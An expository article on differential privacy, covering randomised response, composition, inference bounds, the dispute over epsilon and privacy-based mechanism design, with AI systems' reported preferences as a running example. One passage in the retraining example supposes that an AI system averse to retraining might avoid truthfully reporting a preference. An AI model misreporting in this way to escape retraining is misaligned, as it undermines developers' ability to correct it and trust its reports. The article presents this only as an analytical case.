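# Differential privacy and what an AI system's outputs reveal about its preferences and reports

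## The privacy guarantee and the three things an AI system might keep private

Differential privacy is a mathematical property of randomized procedures that compute something from sensitive data. If a procedure has this property, changing any one entry in the data barely changes the probability of each output, so someone who sees the output can infer only a little about that entry. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) sets out the definition, which dates from 2006, for a trusted server that holds a database and returns slightly noisy answers to analysts' queries. The analysts should learn about the population without learning much about anyone in it.

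A single question to an AI system raises a similar worry. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it would prefer to refuse a task, such as writing advertisements for a casino, and it answers yes. An observer learns the chatbot's preference if its answers always match that preference, and learns nothing if a coin toss decides the answer. Differential privacy measures how much the answer can reveal in the cases in between. But that measure is always relative to some input, and several inputs could explain the "yes". The chatbot may be reporting a preference, following an instruction from the company that runs it, or showing a tendency left by training.

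### The definition

A mechanism is the whole randomised procedure, from input data to released output. Its input is a dataset, and a dataset consists of records. A record is the piece of input whose change the guarantee covers, for instance one patient's row in a hospital database. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one record (authors vary on whether that means swapping a record or adding and removing one, which can shift the numbers by a factor of two). A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

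Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is an additive allowance on top. When δ = 0, the ratio must lie between e^−ε and e^ε, because the bound also holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε is also 0, the two distributions are identical, so the output carries no information about any record. It carries none about the dataset as a whole either, because any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time. Privacy is then perfect, but the statistic is useless. With δ still at 0, changing a record can raise the probability of an outcome by about 10 per cent at ε = 0.1, and by a factor of almost 150 at ε = 5.

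The probabilities in the inequality come only from the mechanism's random choices. The definition contains no assumption about how likely each dataset is or what the observer already knows. Even an observer who has full copies of D and D′ and needs only to learn which is real can learn no more from the output than the ratio allows. A mechanism without randomness therefore satisfies the definition only if its output doesn't depend on its data.

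Differential privacy is a property of the mechanism that produces a published number, not of the number itself. Dwork and Roth (2014) stress in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that differential privacy is "a definition, not an algorithm", so many mechanisms can meet the same ε for the same task, and some will be far more accurate than others.

The allowance δ deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because a value of ε means little unless δ is known to be tiny. Suppose a mechanism picks a thousand people at random from a database of a million and publishes their full records. Each person has only a one in a thousand chance of being exposed, so the mechanism satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Bailie (2026), in *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations*, gives this example and another in which a mechanism publishes the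 entire dataset with probability δ, and concludes that the (ε, δ) version is nonsensical. That seems too strong. Dwork and colleagues want δ to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. With δ at one in a billion, the mechanism that publishes a random sample could not publish even one record. The mechanism that publishes the entire dataset would still be allowed, but it would do so with a probability of only one in a billion.

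### Randomised response

In 1965, four decades before differential privacy was defined, Warner's *Randomized Response* proposed a survey method that satisfies the definition. People often refuse to answer embarrassing questions, or lie, so Warner proposed giving each respondent a spinner that points to the letter A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p. The respondent, who belongs to Group A or Group B, spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to the right group, so a "yes" does not give the respondent away. Warner also described a statistically identical version that is easier to work with, in which the respondent makes a true statement with probability p and a false one otherwise.

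Take p = 3/4 and a yes-or-no question. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says "yes" with probability 1/4. Therefore

Pr["yes" | truth is yes] / Pr["yes" | truth is no] = (3/4) / (1/4) = 3,

and the same ratio holds for "no" with the roles reversed. The record is one respondent's true answer. If the mechanism releases the whole list of noisy answers, the other respondents contribute the same factors to the probability under D and under D′, and those factors cancel. What remains is the factor of 3. Hence e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

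*Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016) presents the same mechanism with two coin flips. The respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A respondent whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, as before.

For any other ε, the probability of a truthful answer is e^ε / (e^ε + 1). At ε = 0.1 the respondent tells the truth 52.5 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss, and at ε = 5, 99.3 per cent of the time. OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* recommends using this probability to explain ε to non-technical readers, and adds that theorists often favour an ε of about 1. Warner's spinner at 3/4 has an ε of about 1.1.

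Although each answer is unreliable, the survey still works. Write π for the true share of people whose answer is yes, and λ for the expected share who say "yes". Then

λ = (3/4)π + (1/4)(1 − π) = 1/4 + π/2, and so π = 2λ − 1/2.

If 400 out of 1,000 respondents say "yes", the estimated share whose true answer is yes is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. This is consistent with the responses, because if 300 people's true answer is yes, on average 225 of them say so and 175 of the other 700 falsely say "yes", which makes 400.

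The privacy protection makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a survey in which everybody answers truthfully and directly. For an evenly split population, Warner calculated that a standard error of five points takes about 400 interviews with p = 3/4, but only 100 with direct questions.

That comparison favours the direct survey because it ignores the problem that people do not answer truthfully. Warner therefore made another comparison, assuming 1,000 interviews, 60 per cent of the population in Group A, and a tenth of Group B falsely claiming to be in Group A when asked directly. The mean squared error of the randomised survey was 3.41 times that of the direct one at p = 0.6, 0.85 times at p = 0.7, and 0.21 times at p = 0.9. Both comparisons assume that respondents follow the spinner honestly, and Warner said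 that only experience could show whether they would.

An AI system could be a respondent in such a survey, but it may not randomize its answers as reliably as a person using a spinner. A chatbot instructed to answer falsely a quarter of the time may do so a tenth of the time, or never, and then ε is no longer ln 3. It is safer to have a small separate program take the chatbot's answer and flip it with probability exactly 1/4.

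### Post-processing and composition

No computation on a protected output can weaken the guarantee, as long as it does not use the original data again. This is called the post-processing property. To see why it holds, let g be any function of the output, S any set of values g can take, and T the set of outputs that g maps into S. Then g(M(D)) is in S exactly when M(D) is in T. The definition covers every set of outputs, including T, so the same ε and δ apply. If g is randomized, the argument holds for each possible result of its random draws, and therefore for the average over them. For example, the ratio of 3 for one noisy "yes" holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power.

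Privacy losses add up when several outputs come from the same data. Under the basic composition rule, a mechanism with parameters ε₁ and δ₁ and another with ε₂ and δ₂, run on the same data with independent randomness, together satisfy the definition with ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂. When both δs are zero, the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of their two probabilities. Changing one record changes one probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the other by at most e^ε₂, so the product changes by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). Two freshly randomised answers to the casino question would therefore allow a ratio of 9, where one allowed 3. Dwork and colleagues prove that the rule also holds when the analyst chooses the second query after seeing the answer to the first.

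Composition is a large part of the definition's appeal, since many older approaches to privacy have no such rule. It is also a burden because, as Bailie points out, a statistical office has to account for every table it will ever publish from a dataset, and each later release uses up more of the total privacy budget.

### A guarantee for people in a database

Dwork and her co-authors defined the standard privacy guarantee for records of people. Dwork and Roth describe it as a promise from whoever holds the data to each person in it that taking part will make almost no difference to what happens to them. In their example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises a smoker's premiums. The insurer knows more about the smoker, who is worse off, but Dwork and Roth don't consider this a breach of privacy because the study would have reached the same conclusion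 with or without that smoker's record. The guarantee limits what each person's record adds to the results, but still lets a study reveal facts about the whole population, which is its purpose.

The US Census Bureau has used differential privacy for its commuting map since 2008 and used it again for the 2020 Census (Dwork 2026, *An American privacy emergency*). *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues 2026) surveys its use in training AI models and generating artificial datasets. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, an order dated 4 June 2026, forbids adding noise to statistics from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the order was issued because of concerns that noise made the figures less accurate, and it does not affect products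 already published. The document also says that some products built on state unemployment-insurance data will keep their noise until the Bureau's agreements with the states that require it are updated.

In all these uses, someone can identify the records. That is harder with a chatbot because of where its answers come from.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, where a token is a word or part of one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*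 (2026), like many other papers, describes this formally as minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. Later stages, called fine-tuning, adjust the same weights further to make the model good at particular tasks and bring its answers closer to what people want.

After that, the weights normally stay fixed. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) says that models "do not learn while in use". Each answer depends on the context, meaning all the text the model has in front of it at that moment. The context includes the system prompt, which the company that runs the chatbot uses to set its general behaviour and which the user usually does not see. The rest is what the user has typed and what the model has already replied. *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension* (2025) explains that such a model has no memory between turns,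 so the software feeds it the entire conversation each time.

The software generates the answer by randomly sampling a token from the model's probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, and higher values flatten the distribution, according to *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025). So the same chatbot, with the same weights and context, may say "yes" to the casino question today and "no" tomorrow.

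A language model's outputs are usually random, but nobody has calibrated that randomness to provide differential privacy. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.999 when its system prompt contains a certain instruction and with probability 0.001 when it does not. The ratio of these probabilities is 999, so ε is at least ln 999, or about 6.9. This is equivalent to randomised response with a respondent who tells the truth 999 times in 1,000. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so there is no randomness.

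### A report, a private context and a disposition

The chatbot in the earlier example said "yes", it would prefer to refuse. An observer might want to learn any of three secrets behind that answer, each found in a different place.

One of the three is the report, which is the answer the system submits to some further mechanism. Suppose a research group asks a thousand different AI systems the casino question and publishes a noisy count of those that said yes. Each answer is a record, neighbouring datasets differ in one answer, and the definition applies as it would to a thousand people. The guarantee protects the submitted answer, whether or not it is true, from readers of the published count. The research group itself sees the raw answers, unless a program like the one above has flipped some of them first.

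The "yes" may instead come from private context, which means facts or instructions that the system holds during a task and is not meant to reveal. For example, the system prompt might tell the chatbot to turn down gambling work and keep the rule secret, or an AI agent negotiating a price might have its client's upper limit in its context. This information is in the input alongside the question, rather than in a survey's dataset, and can influence every token of the reply. One could still treat the context as the dataset and the instruction as a record. The inequality would then require the chatbot to answer in nearly the same way with or without the instruction, but the operator wrote the instruction to change the answers.

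The "yes" may instead reflect a disposition, a stable tendency of the trained model to choose or favour something. A disposition is stored in the weights, so it remains when the operator deletes the system prompt and the user starts a new conversation. No one typed it in as an entry that could be swapped for another. To find it, an observer has to vary everything else, by rewording the question, changing the instructions and offering the task alongside alternatives, and see whether the chatbot still avoids the casino.

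## What the guarantee implies for expected values and for an observer's guess

The definition of differential privacy compares the probabilities of outputs. People usually care about an output's consequences, such as how much they can expect to lose because of it or how sure a reader can become about what they answered. Limits on both follow from the definition in a few lines of algebra.

### Expected values

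Let f be a function that attaches a non-negative number to each output, for example the fine a regulator imposes after reading it. Take δ = 0 and a mechanism whose possible outputs can be listed. For every output s, the definition gives Pr[M(D) = s] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) = s]. Multiplying both sides by f(s) preserves the inequality, because f(s) is never negative. Adding up over all outputs then gives

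E[f(M(D))] = Σ f(s) · Pr[M(D) = s] ≤ e^ε · Σ f(s) · Pr[M(D′) = s] = e^ε · E[f(M(D′))].

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, include this short proof and note that it was already known.

The proof breaks down if f can be negative. In randomised response with a spinner set at 3/4, suppose "yes" pays 1 and "no" costs 1. The expected payoff is 1/2 for someone whose true answer is yes and −1/2 for someone whose true answer is no. Three times −1/2 is −3/2, which is less than 1/2, so the inequality fails. If the payoff has a known minimum, adding a constant to make it non-negative solves the problem. Otherwise the bound needs an extra term. For a variant of the definition with a different notion of neighbour, *Concentration Bounds for High Sensitivity Functions Through Differential Privacy* (2017) proves that

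E[f(M(D))] ≤ e^−ε · E[f(M(D′))] + (e^ε − e^−ε) · E[|f(M(D′))|],

and the same argument works for the ordinary one.

When δ is above zero, going output by output is wasteful, because it would add δ once for every output. It is better to work with sets. Suppose f lies between 0 and B. The average of such a quantity equals the area under the curve that shows, for each t, the probability of exceeding t. The outputs with f above t form a set, so the definition applies to each t in turn:

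E[f(M(D))] = ∫₀ᴮ Pr[f(M(D)) > t] dt ≤ ∫₀ᴮ (e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) > t] + δ) dt = e^ε · E[f(M(D′))] + δB.

With a maximum fine of £1 million and δ at one in a billion, the extra term is a tenth of a penny.

Without the maximum, the bound can fail completely. For example, a mechanism might print a special code with probability δ if a certain record is present, and never print it otherwise. If the code costs someone V and every other output costs nothing, the expected cost is δV with the record and zero without it, so no multiple of the second can bound the first. With δ = one in a billion and V = £1 trillion, the expected cost with the record is £1,000. *The Cost of Privacy in Generalized Linear Models* (2020) handles unbounded quantities by applying the definition only up to some cut-off T. This leaves a term of 2δT, plus the contribution to the average from values beyond T, which needs a separate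 argument to control.

With δ = 0 no such code can exist, because any output that is impossible under D′ is also impossible under D. The bound on the ratio then holds for payoffs of any size, but the difference between the expected payoffs can still be enormous. If "yes" pays V under the same spinner, the expected payoffs are 3V/4 and V/4, which differ by V/2.

### Telling two datasets apart

Suppose an observer knows that the data are either D or D′. The observer picks a set A of outputs, then guesses D if the output falls in A and D′ otherwise. The observer correctly guesses D with probability Pr[M(D) ∈ A] if the data are D, and wrongly guesses D with probability Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] if they are D′. The total variation distance between the two output distributions is the largest difference between these probabilities over all choices of A. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when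 the output always reveals which dataset was used. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (Ghazi and Issa, 2023) equivalently describes it as 1 minus the smallest achievable sum of the observer's two error rates.

This distance is also the observer's distinguishing advantage. If both datasets are equally likely before the observer sees the output, the best guess is right with probability (1 + advantage)/2, so an observer with an advantage of 0 does no better than chance.

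The limit on the advantage comes from using the definition twice, as in the proof in *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026). Write a for Pr[M(D) ∈ A] and b for Pr[M(D′) ∈ A]. Applying the definition to A, and then to all the outputs outside A with the datasets swapped, gives

a ≤ e^ε · b + δ and 1 − b ≤ e^ε · (1 − a) + δ.

Subtracting b from both sides of the left inequality, and 1 − a from both sides of the right one, gives

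a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1) · b + δ and a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1) · (1 − a) + δ.

The sum of these two is 2(a − b) ≤ (e^ε − 1) · (1 − (a − b)) + 2δ. Solving for a − b,

a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

For δ = 0, the limit is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) also writes as tanh(ε/2). The limit never exceeds ε/2.

Randomised response reaches this limit exactly. With the spinner at 3/4, a is 3/4 and b is 1/4, so the advantage is 1/2, which equals (3 − 1)/(3 + 1). A lemma by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, which *Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) restates, shows why randomised response is the worst case. For any mechanism with δ = 0 and any two neighbouring datasets D and D′, someone who sees only a randomised-response answer to "is it D or D′?" can process it into an output with exactly the distribution the mechanism would have produced. Processing adds no information about the data,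 so the mechanism cannot reveal more than the randomised-response answer.

The table shows the limits for δ = 0. The last column gives the largest share of true cases that an observer can catch while making false accusations at most 5 per cent of the time.

| ε | Largest advantage | Best chance of guessing right between two equally likely datasets | Most true cases caught with 5% false accusations |
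|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 62% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.987 | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

For small ε, the last column is 5 per cent multiplied by e^ε. *That which we call private* (2019) takes this rule, with δ added, from earlier work by Hall and colleagues. At ε = 1 the cautious observer catches fewer than one case in seven, far fewer than an advantage of 0.46 might suggest.

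Older papers give weaker limits for the same guarantee. Many study membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) limited the attacker's advantage to e^ε − 1, and *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) pointed out that this limit is meaningless when it exceeds 1, which happens for any ε above about 0.69. *That which we call private* lowered the limit to 1 − e^−ε when δ = 0, or 0.63 at ε = 1. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) credits the current limit, 0.46 at ε = 1, to Humphries and colleagues, and notes that it holds even if the attacker chooses both datasets.

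Many mechanisms stay below the limit. A common one, the Laplace mechanism, adds random noise to a number, drawing the noise from a distribution that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. Ghazi and Issa calculate that its total variation is 1 − e^(−ε/2), or 0.39 at ε = 1. They recommend tracking total variation alongside ε and δ because this gives tighter overall bounds when many outputs come from the same data.

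But a small total variation distance doesn't protect individuals the way a small ε does. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows this with a mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen record out of n. Changing one person's record shifts the mechanism's output distribution by at most 1/n in total variation, yet every run exposes someone's record.

### From prior to posterior

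An observer rarely starts out with exactly even odds. Bayes' rule covers the general case, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. Suppose the observer knows every record except one and is considering two possible values for it, which correspond to D and D′. After seeing output s, the odds are

Pr[D | s] / Pr[D′ | s] = (Pr[M(D) = s] / Pr[M(D′) = s]) · (Pr[D] / Pr[D′]).

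For δ = 0, the first factor on the right lies between e^−ε and e^ε, so the output can multiply or divide the odds by at most e^ε. A prior probability p can therefore rise to at most

e^ε · p / (1 − p + e^ε · p).

A prior of 50 per cent can rise to at most 73 per cent at ε = 1 and 88 per cent at ε = 2. A prior of 1 per cent can rise to at most 2.7 per cent at ε = 1, 60 per cent at ε = 5 and 97 per cent at ε = 8.

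A reader might know 999 of the thousand AI systems' answers to the casino question and think the last system equally likely to have said yes or no. If the published count has ε = 1, seeing it will leave the reader between 27 and 73 per cent sure that the last system said yes.

Bailie and Gong (2023), in *Differential Privacy*, also prove that the posterior probability lies within a factor of e^ε of the prior when the other records are fixed. The bound on odds is more useful for likely events. At ε = 1, for example, the bound on probabilities sets no upper limit for an event with a prior of 50 per cent, because 2.7 times 50 per cent is more than 100 per cent. Bailie and Gong also show that if the datasets the observer considers possible can differ in k records, the factor becomes e^(kε). For an observer who knows none of the thousand answers, even ε = 0.1 allows a factor of e^100.

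A less informed reader gets a weaker guarantee because they have more to learn from the survey, including things the survey exists to reveal. If the count shows that 950 of the 1,000 systems said yes, a reader who had no idea beforehand will now think it very likely that any given system said yes. Kasiviswanathan and Smith use the earlier example of the insurer and the smoking study to argue that no useful mechanism can keep every observer's posterior close to their prior.

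They propose instead comparing what the observer believes after seeing the real output with what the observer would have believed if the mechanism had run with a default value in place of one person's record. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, the probabilities in these two posteriors differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε), whatever the observer believed at the start. This bound holds even if the observer believes the records are correlated, but the output may then still reveal a good deal about a person through other people's records.

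A positive δ weakens all of this for rare outputs. An observer who sees the special code in the earlier example is certain that the record is present, however small δ is. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) derives a limit on the posterior that depends on the probability of the output and stops constraining the posterior as that probability approaches zero. Kasiviswanathan and Smith conclude that δ should be smaller than about ε²/n for a database of n records. With ε = 0.1 and a million records, δ should be smaller than about one in a hundred million.

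### When someone acts on the output

The bound on expected values also applies to decisions. Suppose a developer sees only the noisy count from the survey and will retrain its systems if the count is above some threshold. The decision depends only on the noisy count, so by post-processing it has the same guarantee. Let f be 1 if the developer retrains and 0 if not, so its expected value is the probability of retraining. If that probability is 20 per cent when one particular system answers "no", then changing the answer to "yes" can raise it to at most 22.1 per cent at ε = 0.1, or 54 per cent at ε = 1.

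For a reward between 0 and B, total variation gives a better limit on the difference. The expected reward is again the area under the curve of Pr[f > t] from 0 to B. Changing one record moves each of those probabilities by at most the total variation, so it changes the expected reward by at most B · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). On a scale from 0 to 100 points, one answer can change the expected reward by up to 5 points at ε = 0.1 and up to 46 points at ε = 1. Nissim and colleagues give a simpler limit of 2ε on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 100-point scale, that is 20 points at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 1 it is 200 points, which is too large to be useful.

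These limits assume that the report affects the decision only through the protected output, so they do not apply if the developer reads the raw answers. Suppose a separate program first flips each answer with probability 1/4, as suggested earlier, and the developer retrains on every "yes" it outputs. A system then has a 75 per cent chance of being retrained if it answered yes and a 25 per cent chance if it answered no. A system that would rather avoid retraining may find that difference too large to risk answering yes.

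Economists use the same reasoning to limit what anyone can gain by lying. *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (Reusche and Della Penna, 2021) applies it to an auction whose rules a neural network learns from the bids. As a result, bidders can't change their own expected benefit by more than about ε by changing what they report.

### The dispute over interpreting ε

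These formulas turn a given ε into a limit, but somebody still has to choose ε. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) stated that there was no consensus on good values of ε, and many people have treated this as a weakness of differential privacy. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains the methods behind the 2020 US Census to statisticians, with a focus on how to interpret parameters such as ε.

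One way to choose ε is to work backwards from the Bayesian limit. If an agency will tolerate a reader going from 50 to 60 per cent sure, the odds may rise from 1 to 1.5, so ε can be at most ln 1.5, or about 0.4. If it will tolerate a rise from 1 to 5 per cent, the odds may grow by a factor of 5.2, so ε can be as high as 1.65. The right ε therefore depends on which readers the agency has in mind and how much a given rise in confidence would hurt the person concerned, neither of which can be calculated from a formula.

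Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, replies that this difficulty is inherent to privacy and would affect any rigorous method. People have poor intuitions about privacy risk. In the 1990s, removing names from medical records seemed safe, until Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out about 87 per cent of Americans. In Cyffers's view, describing ε as mysterious drives organisations towards methods that are easier to explain but don't protect anyone. She thinks anyone who proposes an alternative should have to show that it is safe, rather than wait for privacy researchers to break it.

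This is convincing as a comparison with the alternatives, but less so as evidence that ε is easy to choose. Cyffers advises paying attention to its order of magnitude rather than its exact value, but ε = 1 and ε = 8 are less than an order of magnitude apart, and the largest advantage rises from 0.46 to 0.999 between them. The advice is sound for values below 0.1 or above 10, but most of the hard choices lie between those values.

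Cyffers also argues that a large ε can still offer real protection when there are many possible answers. Her example is randomised response over 3,790 emoji. At ε = ln 3, the mechanism returns a wrong emoji 99.92 per cent of the time. Returning the right one with probability 75 per cent, as the yes-or-no version does at ln 3, takes an ε of about 9.3. The arithmetic is correct, but the two cases aren't equally private. Seeing the output takes an observer from 50 to 75 per cent sure of the yes-or-no answer, but from 0.03 to 75 per cent sure of the emoji. At the larger ε, an observer who had already narrowed the choice to two emoji, and then saw one of them, would be 99.99 per cent sure. The casino question has only two answers, so Cyffers's argument wouldn't justify a large ε there.

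People want large values of ε because stronger privacy lowers accuracy. Cyffers reports that the best ordinary image classifiers reach about 90 per cent accuracy on a standard test called ImageNet, compared with 39.2 per cent for a fully private one at ε = 8. Even at that value, the theorem rules out almost nothing. Known attacks often succeed much less than the theorem permits, and researchers can measure this by running them, which is called auditing. But an audit covers only the attacks somebody has thought of, the same objection Cyffers raises to rival methods. Nissim and colleagues make a more limited case for mechanisms with large ε, arguing that the worst ratio may occur only on very unlikely outputs, so ε can greatly overstate the typical loss.

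Some researchers prefer newer definitions, such as Rényi or Gaussian differential privacy, which track privacy loss more precisely. Cyffers is happy for them to use these internally but wants the final result converted to ε and δ so that people can compare systems. Others see small values of ε as an obstacle to progress in machine learning. She replies that privacy is valuable in itself, not merely as a way to get access to more data. She accepts that no value of ε will be satisfactory for some tasks. If a system is meant to predict exactly what it is supposed to hide, accuracy and privacy conflict directly.

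Her most useful warning is that a small ε can come from favourable accounting. Apple advertised an ε of 1 when it first deployed differential privacy, but the system allowed a total of 16 per day, which adds up to 112 in a week under basic composition. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes the technology as relatively mature but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to use and adopt.

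Bailie and Gong consider the meaning of differential privacy unsettled. They say that ε may not be the central concern, because the limits on what anyone can learn also depend on how the definition measures the distance between datasets. Cyffers is confident in ε, but agrees that the choice of neighbouring datasets, and of what counts as the output, deserves more scrutiny than the value of ε.

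## When the guarantee makes truthful reporting nearly optimal

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules, such as those of auctions and elections, that work well even if every participant is selfish. This is difficult because participants can lie. A buyer may understate what a product is worth to them to get a lower price, and a voter may abandon a favourite who can't win. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) showed that the privacy guarantee reduces the incentive to lie. If one person's report can barely change the outcome, that person can't gain much by lying.

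### From small influence to approximate truthfulness

The argument applies the bound on expected values to the person making the report. Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome, scaled here so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Take a mechanism with δ = 0 and fix everyone else's reports. Write U(truth) for a participant's expected utility after an honest report and U(lie) for their expected utility after some other report. For ε up to 1,

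U(truth) ≥ e^−ε · U(lie) ≥ (1 − ε) · U(lie) ≥ U(lie) − ε.

*Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) gives this proof. A lie can raise expected utility by at most ε, whatever the others report, and economists call a mechanism with this property approximately truthful. The limit based on total variation is tighter. Under it, someone with £100 at stake and ε = 0.1 can gain at most £5 by lying.

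The designer doesn't need to know what the participants want, because the bound holds for every utility function in this range. Roth also proves the converse. If someone gets utility 1 from outcomes in a set S and 0 from all others, their expected utility is the probability of S, so a bound that holds for every choice of S is the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0.

People who coordinate their lies can gain more than one person lying alone. If k people change their reports together, expected utility can change by a factor of up to e^(kε). *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Avigad, 2008), a set of seminar slides on McSherry and Talwar's paper, applies this limit to the group's combined utility, so the limit holds even if members pay one another. For ten people at ε = 0.1, the factor is about 2.7, which is a weak limit.

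### The exponential mechanism

A designer can often get differential privacy by adding noise to a number, but this works badly for prices. If the best price is exactly what most buyers are willing to pay, adding a penny can reduce the seller's revenue to almost nothing. McSherry and Talwar therefore introduced the exponential mechanism, which picks an outcome at random but strongly favours good ones. It needs a score q(D, o) for how good outcome o is, given the reports D. Write Δ for the most that one report can change any outcome's score. The mechanism picks o with probability

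Pr[o] = exp(ε · q(D, o) / 2Δ) / Σ exp(ε · q(D, o′) / 2Δ),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o′. Changing one report multiplies or divides the numerator by at most e^(ε/2), and the same is true of the sum below it. The probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

In a vote between two options with 100 voters and ε = 0.1, the score is the number of votes, so Δ = 1 and each option wins with probability proportional to exp(0.05 × votes). If the vote splits 60 to 40, the weights are e³ ≈ 20.1 and e² ≈ 7.4, and the leader wins 73.1 per cent of the time. If one of the leader's supporters switches, the split becomes 59 to 41 and the leader's chance of winning falls by two percentage points, to 71.1 per cent.

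A majority of 60 to 40 would always win an ordinary election, but privacy introduces a 27 per cent chance of the wrong result here. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the leader's chance of winning to 52.5 per cent. A larger electorate makes the result more reliable. With 1,000 voters split 600 to 400 and ε back at 0.1, the leader wins 99.995 per cent of the time.

Roth proves a general version of this. If there are N possible outcomes, the chance that the chosen outcome's score falls short of the best by (2Δ/ε)(ln N + t) or more is at most e^−t. For two options at ε = 0.1, the chance of a shortfall of 74 votes or more is at most 5 per cent. The 74-vote figure doesn't depend on the number of voters, so it is too large to be useful with a hundred voters but negligible with a million.

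In a vote between two options, nobody gains by lying, because a vote for the other option can only help that option. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more possible winners, every non-random voting rule either sometimes rewards lying or lets one voter dictate the result. *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (Birrell and Pass, 2011) shows that a random rule that rewards lying only slightly can approximate any non-random rule.

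The exponential mechanism is one such rule. Suppose that options A, B and C have 45, 40 and 15 votes, and that one of C's supporters gets utility 1 from C, 0.8 from B and 0 from A. At ε = 0.1, this person's expected utility is 0.423 if they vote honestly for C and 0.427 if they switch to B. Lying still raises their expected utility, but only by 0.4 per cent of the difference between their best and worst outcomes. In an ordinary election with A and B tied for the lead, the same switch would make B win.

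### What the argument assumes

The proof compares two situations that differ in one report, so it requires separate reporters, each able to change their report while the others stay the same. The stakes must also be limited. An ε of 0.1 would do little to reassure someone who would lose their livelihood under one of the outcomes, because 5 per cent of an enormous loss is still large. Roth also assumes that participants are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff.

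As with the retraining decision earlier, the report must also affect its author only through the mechanism's output, so the limit doesn't help if an employer can see how each employee voted. Finally, participants have to believe that the guarantee and its conditions hold. Someone who suspects that the organisers added no randomness will vote as if there were none, even if the organisers did add it.

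### Lying costs almost nothing too

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, found a serious weakness in McSherry and Talwar's argument. If no report changes the outcome much, a participant gains little from either honesty or lying, so every possible report is nearly the best one. In the election with 1,000 voters, a supporter of the leader who votes for the other option lowers the leader's chance of winning by about one in 200,000. Any other motive, such as a small bribe or wanting to annoy the organisers, could easily matter more.

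Worse, lying can be the best choice for each buyer. In a version of their example with 100 buyers, a seller can charge 50p or £1 for a download worth £1.20 to each of them. The seller asks the buyers what they would pay, picks a price with the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1, using revenue in pounds as the score, and lets anyone buy at that price. If everyone is honest, the price is £1 with probability 92.4 per cent. One buyer who claims a value of 50p lowers this to 92.1 per cent and saves about a fifth of a penny on average. The gain is tiny, but understating is the best strategy whatever the other buyers do. If all 100 do it, the probability of the higher price falls to 7.6 per cent, and average revenue per buyer drops from 96p to 54p.

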